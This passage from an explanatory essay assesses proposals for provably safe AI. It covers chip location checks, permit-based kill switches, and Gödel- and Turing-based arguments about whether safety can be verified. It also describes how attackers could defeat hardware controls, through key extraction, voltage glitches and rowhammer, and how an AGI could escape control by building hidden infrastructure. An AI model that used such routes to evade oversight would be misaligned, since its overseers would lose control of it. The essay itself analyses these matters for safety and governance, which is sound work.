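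An attacker can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors timing replies over the satellite positioning that Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested, although timing is much less precise. The theorem proves only where the signing key is, so an attacker who extracts the key could leave it in Singapore and move the chip. A slow reply also doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy.

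Governments are interested in this kind of check because smugglers take American AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends it, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The report describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

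Nvidia already has software that estimates a chip's location from the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed. Customers choose whether to use it, and Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that Nvidia does not present it as a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check. The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

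These systems would report a chip's location. A geofenced chip would also have to stop working outside its permitted area, which gives people more reason to tamper with it and makes errors more serious.

### AI that expires or needs permits

An expiry date needs a trustworthy clock, because the program can run past that date if the clock stops when someone disconnects the power or if an attacker can set it back. Petrie and Aarne therefore include accurate timekeeping among their design goals. A chip could also ask a server for the time and include a random number in the request. If the server signs the time and the number together, an attacker cannot reuse an old reply.

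Throttled AI may not need new chips. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware (the basic software built into a device) might be enough to make existing chips require periodic permits from a regulator or the manufacturer. The manufacturer would probably have to help, since many chips accept only firmware it has signed. The voltage glitch that defeats the signature check at start-up could also defeat the permits.

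To use permits as a kill switch, the regulator has to choose how quickly they expire. If they last an hour, cutting off the supply stops every dependent chip within an hour, but so does a network failure or an attack on the regulator's servers. If they last 30 days, a short outage does no harm, but a dangerous AI could keep running for up to a month.

Legislators have been more cautious about permits than about location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves throttling to a feasibility study. Foster wants to go further. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and that the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

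## Is proof possible in principle, and is it the only path?

Foster's licence would control who may use a chip, but it would not ensure that the programs on it are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proof that the programs are safe, and they use a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that only such proof will protect people from a hostile AGI. Other researchers use theorems by Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that such proofs are impossible. The theorems are correct, but people on both sides have drawn conclusions that do not follow from them.

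### The argument from completeness

Gödel's completeness theorem is about axioms and the structures that fit them. If a statement is true in every structure that fits the axioms, then it has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to computers:

1. Even the largest computer has only a finite number of states.
2. If a safety property of such a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
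3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
4. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

They conclude that people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

Step 2 is right if the axioms describe the machine completely. Consider a three-bit counter, which holds a number from 0 to 7 and wraps around after 7. It starts at 0, and the safety property is that it never reaches 5. If it goes up by 2 each time, it passes through 0, 2, 4 and 6 before returning to 0, and this list of states proves the property. If it goes up by 3, it passes through 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7 and 2 before reaching 5, so the list is a counterexample. A finite machine that follows fixed rules must eventually repeat a state, so listing its states always produces either a proof or a counterexample.

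Step 2 can fail for a machine with unlimited memory. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when he wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true but can't be proved from the usual axioms, the program is safe but nobody can prove it from those axioms. On a real computer, the numbers eventually become too large for memory, so there must be either a proof that the program is safe on that computer or a counterexample.

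Step 2 also depends on how fully the axioms describe the computer. If engineers leave out a detail, there may be no proof that a safe computer is safe, because the axioms also fit some other machine that is unsafe.

### Long proofs and long searches

Gödel's theorem does not limit the length of a proof. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could list every state even by writing a billion of them on each atom.

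A good design can make the proof short again. A 300-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 never reaches 5, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. But an existing program may have no such simple reason for being safe, and the shortest proof of its safety could then be far too long for any computer.

A proof may exist even if nobody has found it. In Anthropic's October study, Claude failed to prove that some of the programs were safe, but some of those programs may still be safe.

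The attacker has to search too. Suppose a door opens to anyone who enters the right 256-bit key. The claim that nobody without the key can ever get in can't be proved because it is false, since an intruder could guess the key. But at a trillion guesses a second, trying half of the possible keys would take about 2 × 10^57 years, so this flaw does no harm even though everyone knows about it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's own scheme relies on cryptographic keys. A sensible requirement for such a scheme is that an attacker with a stated amount of computing power has only a tiny chance of getting in. Cryptographers prove many statements like this, but usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, so even a very strong guarantee may rest on an unproved assumption.

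The completeness argument is more convincing as a practical warning. A defender has to cover every case, while an attacker needs only one, and an AI can study a program's code for clues instead of guessing. In the October study, attempts to prove programs safe uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. This is a good reason to prove whatever one can, but it does not show that every system without a proof has a flaw that an AGI could find. A proof also does not stop an attacker who uses a physical effect outside the proof's model, such as rowhammer.

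### The halting problem

In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. This program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

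*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to harm. For any program M, one can write a new program that simulates M and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if M stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem (1953) states more generally that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

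Pérez-Acle applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that reads an AI's programs and approves or rejects them on evidence that a machine can check. He considers three rules:

- The program never opens the safe.
- It publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives.
- It eventually answers every request.

If a program opens the safe, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it happen. But no fixed system of checkable evidence can verify every program that keeps the safe shut. For the rules about secrets and requests, no such system can even confirm every violation; for example, a program that has not yet answered a request may just be slow.

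Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given gatekeeper can never approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the search goes on forever and the safe stays shut. In his tests, this program was only about 940 characters longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

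### Designing programs so that people can verify them

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design the systems that matter with a proof in mind. With proof-carrying code, for example, the gatekeeper rejects any program that lacks a valid proof. This excludes some safe programs, but the gatekeeper never has to decide whether a program is safe.

Pérez-Acle agrees that this is possible. He proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, already rejects any program it cannot prove safe.

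How much it matters that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs depends on which ones it rejects. A program that only searches for its own approval is no loss. Developers can also rewrite many useful programs to make them easier to verify. For example, the Goldbach program could print the number it finds instead of opening the safe, which would make the proof trivial. If a program sometimes needs to open the safe, engineers can put a guard in front of the safe and verify only the guard. This works because a guard can recognise an attempt to open a safe. No guard can recognise harm in general, but that is a specification problem that has little to do with the halting problem.

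Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs he could classify, running each one for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. But when he wrote programs specifically to fool eight gatekeepers, the seven that took shortcuts always misjudged the program written against them. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time allowed was always right. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this sort of adversary. A gatekeeper that rejects any program whose safety is in doubt cannot let a dangerous one through this way, although it may reject some useful ones.

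Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also favour designing AI so that its alignment can be proved. They accept that no algorithm can check the alignment of every AI model, but propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved aligned and requiring that it always halt.

A program that is guaranteed to stop can still be hard to check. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that is always right about programs with m bits of memory may need on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. Building programs from proved operations also works only for properties that carry over from the parts to the whole. If no part of a program writes outside its own memory, neither does the whole program. But a program that reads a file and then sends a message can leak a secret, even if each operation is harmless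 on its own.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects similar worst-case results. For one idealised kind of transformer, verifying even simple properties can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He notes that this does not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely avoid the problem because they want to verify ordinary code instead of neural networks.

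*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But Omohundro's rule that infrastructure should block any action that lacks a proof does not require predicting the AI. A chess program can likewise reject illegal moves without predicting what its opponent will play.

### Can a safe and trusted system be an AGI?

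Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They define these words strictly:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** the system has at least some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

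In the simplest case, an AI called A judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once.

1. If A answered that G always stops, G would run forever and A would have made a false claim.
2. If A is safe, it therefore never gives this answer, so G stops.
3. People who trust A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, but A cannot report the result without making it false.

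A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI by this definition.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for time limits. A needs almost T steps to establish that a certain program does not stop within T steps, while people who trust A can prove it in a few lines. In another version, A is allowed to answer with probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, but it always declines to judge a certain program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

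The proofs are correct, but the result is surprising mainly because the definition of AGI is so demanding. A system that surpassed humans at everything else would not count as AGI if it failed one puzzle designed to defeat it. Humans would fail a similar test. Suppose a lamp lights up unless Alice says that it will. If Alice never makes false claims, the lamp lights up. Everyone else who trusts her can work this out and say so in advance, but Alice cannot say it without making it false. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

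Their definition of safety also differs from meeting a specification. An AI that writes login software and proves it secure can answer "don't know" about G without letting an intruder in. Tegmark and Omohundro require only that the AI supply proofs for the programs people want to run. The theorem would be a serious obstacle if their plan required one AI to judge every possible program, including programs that consult that AI.

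### AI that rewrites itself

A 2026 theorem extends Rice's theorem to AI that modifies itself. For a broad class of ways programs can rewrite themselves, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The proof treats keeping the safety property when rewritten as another property of what a program computes, then applies Rice's theorem to it.

A program can keep changing and still have a permanent guarantee. Suppose a program prints 0 and rewrites itself every night to print a number 4 higher. A line of algebra proves that it will always print an even number. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an AI must stop changing, and so stop being general, to have a permanent guarantee. It rules out a method that works for every self-modifying program, but not a proof about one that engineers have designed to preserve a property.

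A related argument is that only another AGI could supervise an AGI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true if the supervisor has to predict everything the AGI will do. Checking a proof is much easier, because the checker only has to read the proof it is given. If every new version of the AI must supply a proof before it runs, the checker can stay the same while the AI changes. But the AI then has to wait for each check, and a rival that does not wait may improve faster.

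### The meaning of "only"

In their abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. This is almost true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Later they make the stronger claim that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). They add that supporters of other approaches should explain in detail how they would guarantee success. But their own scheme offers a guarantee only if nearly everyone adopts it, and no theorem can ensure that.

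The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He accepts that people can fully verify something as simple as a tic-tac-toe program, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

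One of his arguments is that control and safety conflict. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, an AI that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a highway, which is unsafe. An AI that instead decides what is best for the passenger may drive to the gym without waiting for an order, and the passenger has then lost control. But people can agree on limits in advance. A car could obey every order except an order to stop in a traffic lane, and engineers could write that as a specification.

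Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that building a provably safe AI would not stop others from running unsafe ones. Someone could copy the program, remove its safety features and distribute the altered version too widely for anyone to recall it. Or another developer could independently build an equally capable AI with no safety features. The original proof would still be valid, so this is a problem of politics and access rather than a limit on proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to solve it with hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof.

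### Universal adoption

They would require all providers of "sufficiently powerful" hardware to build in this refusal. The scope of that rule depends on what hardware a dangerous AI needs. In 2024 Omohundro pointed out that Llama 3.1 8B, a small AI model that anyone could download, ran on a $90 Raspberry Pi computer. That model is not an AGI, but running a finished model generally takes far less hardware than training it. Suppose the world has 10 million powerful chips and 99% of them enforce the rule. If a dangerous model runs on eight chips, the other 100,000 could run 12,500 copies.

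A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so the rule would have to cover most of the relevant hardware before anyone released or leaked a dangerous model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacing the chips used in frontier AI development would take roughly four to eight years, which suggests how early governments would have to start.

### The governance problem

Tegmark and Omohundro treat governance as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing incentives so that people, companies and other organisations do best for themselves when they also benefit others. They list some earlier solutions: evolution produced empathy and love, people invented gossip to discourage lying and freeloading, and legal systems punish those who harm others. But clever adversaries find ways around such mechanisms. The paper describes corporations as artificial agents that are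 relatively dumb but have become increasingly good at capturing their regulators. An AGI might be much better at this, and moral emotions and courts might not restrain it.

They hope that provable contracts can make participants bear the costs they impose on others, and perhaps eliminate such conflicts completely. For example, suppose two countries are deciding whether to enforce the hardware rule. The table gives an invented score for each outcome, with country A's score first:

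| | B enforces the rule | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country scores higher by not enforcing the rule, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both enforcing it. A contract that automatically takes 2 points from any country that does not enforce the rule would make enforcing the better choice in every case. If country B enforces, country A would get 3 for enforcing and 2 for not enforcing. If B does not enforce, A would get 1 for enforcing and 0 for not enforcing.

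But both countries first have to accept the contract, and each still has a reason to refuse while the other accepts. A provable contract can make an agreement hard to break, but people have to reach it through ordinary politics.

### The transition

Omohundro wrote in 2024 that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life. He ranked four options, starting with the safest: not creating AI, pausing long enough to build safe infrastructure, restricting powerful AI to a few regulated government laboratories, and tightly controlling GPUs and data centres. He thought it was already too late for all of them.

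He expects people to replace insecure power-grid controllers, phone systems and voting machines only after large-scale AI attacks begin, so he wants detailed plans ready by then. A commenter thought there was no need to wait, because companies already pay for secure chips that are only "probably good enough", so provably secure ones could sell now.

Waiting for a disaster is risky because people might not keep enough control afterwards to carry out the plan. Yampolskiy repeats a warning that humanity will get only one chance to solve the hardest version of the control problem.

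Even a complete network of protected hardware would not cover an AGI that built its own infrastructure in hiding, perhaps underground or away from Earth. Omohundro tentatively proposed an extensive network of sensors that provably send no information unless they detect a specified situation. Countries might accept these sensors under a treaty because their other national secrets would not be revealed. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

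Controls on chip factories could make hidden construction much harder at first, since an AI would need computing power before it had factories of its own. They would help less against an AI that had already learned to make chips in secret.

### Whether weaker assurance could be enough

Yampolskiy argues that partial safety does not exist when humanity's survival is at stake. Small risks do add up, and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century. But cutting the yearly risk to 0.01% raises that chance to 99%, so degrees of safety matter a great deal, even for existential risks. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would also leave some risk, because its proofs depend on models of hardware.

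The chance of adoption may matter as much as the strength of the guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide proof requirement would always work but has only a 20% chance of being in place in time. A weaker set of measures might include proofs for the most important software, quantified limits on risk, monitoring, and restricted access to dangerous equipment. If these measures work 90% of the time and have an 80% chance of being in place in time, their probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, compared with 20% for the proof requirement.

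Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an adversary can fake evidence. This worry applies mainly to evidence from the AI's own behaviour, and is less serious for facts the AI cannot easily influence, such as whether its computer has a network connection. Their scheme also needs evidence about such facts, because someone has to establish that a chip matches its verified design.

Großmann doubts that verifying each system would be enough. He argues that AI systems which individually do what people want can still cause harm through their effects on one another and on society. For example, suppose a heater provably runs whenever a room is below 20 degrees, and an air conditioner provably runs whenever it is above 18. At 19 degrees both run as specified, but they waste electricity working against each other. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to verify how systems work together, so engineers could add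 a requirement that the two machines never run at the same time. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and people keep adding new systems. Großmann therefore regards AI safety as continuing work that no single verification can finish.
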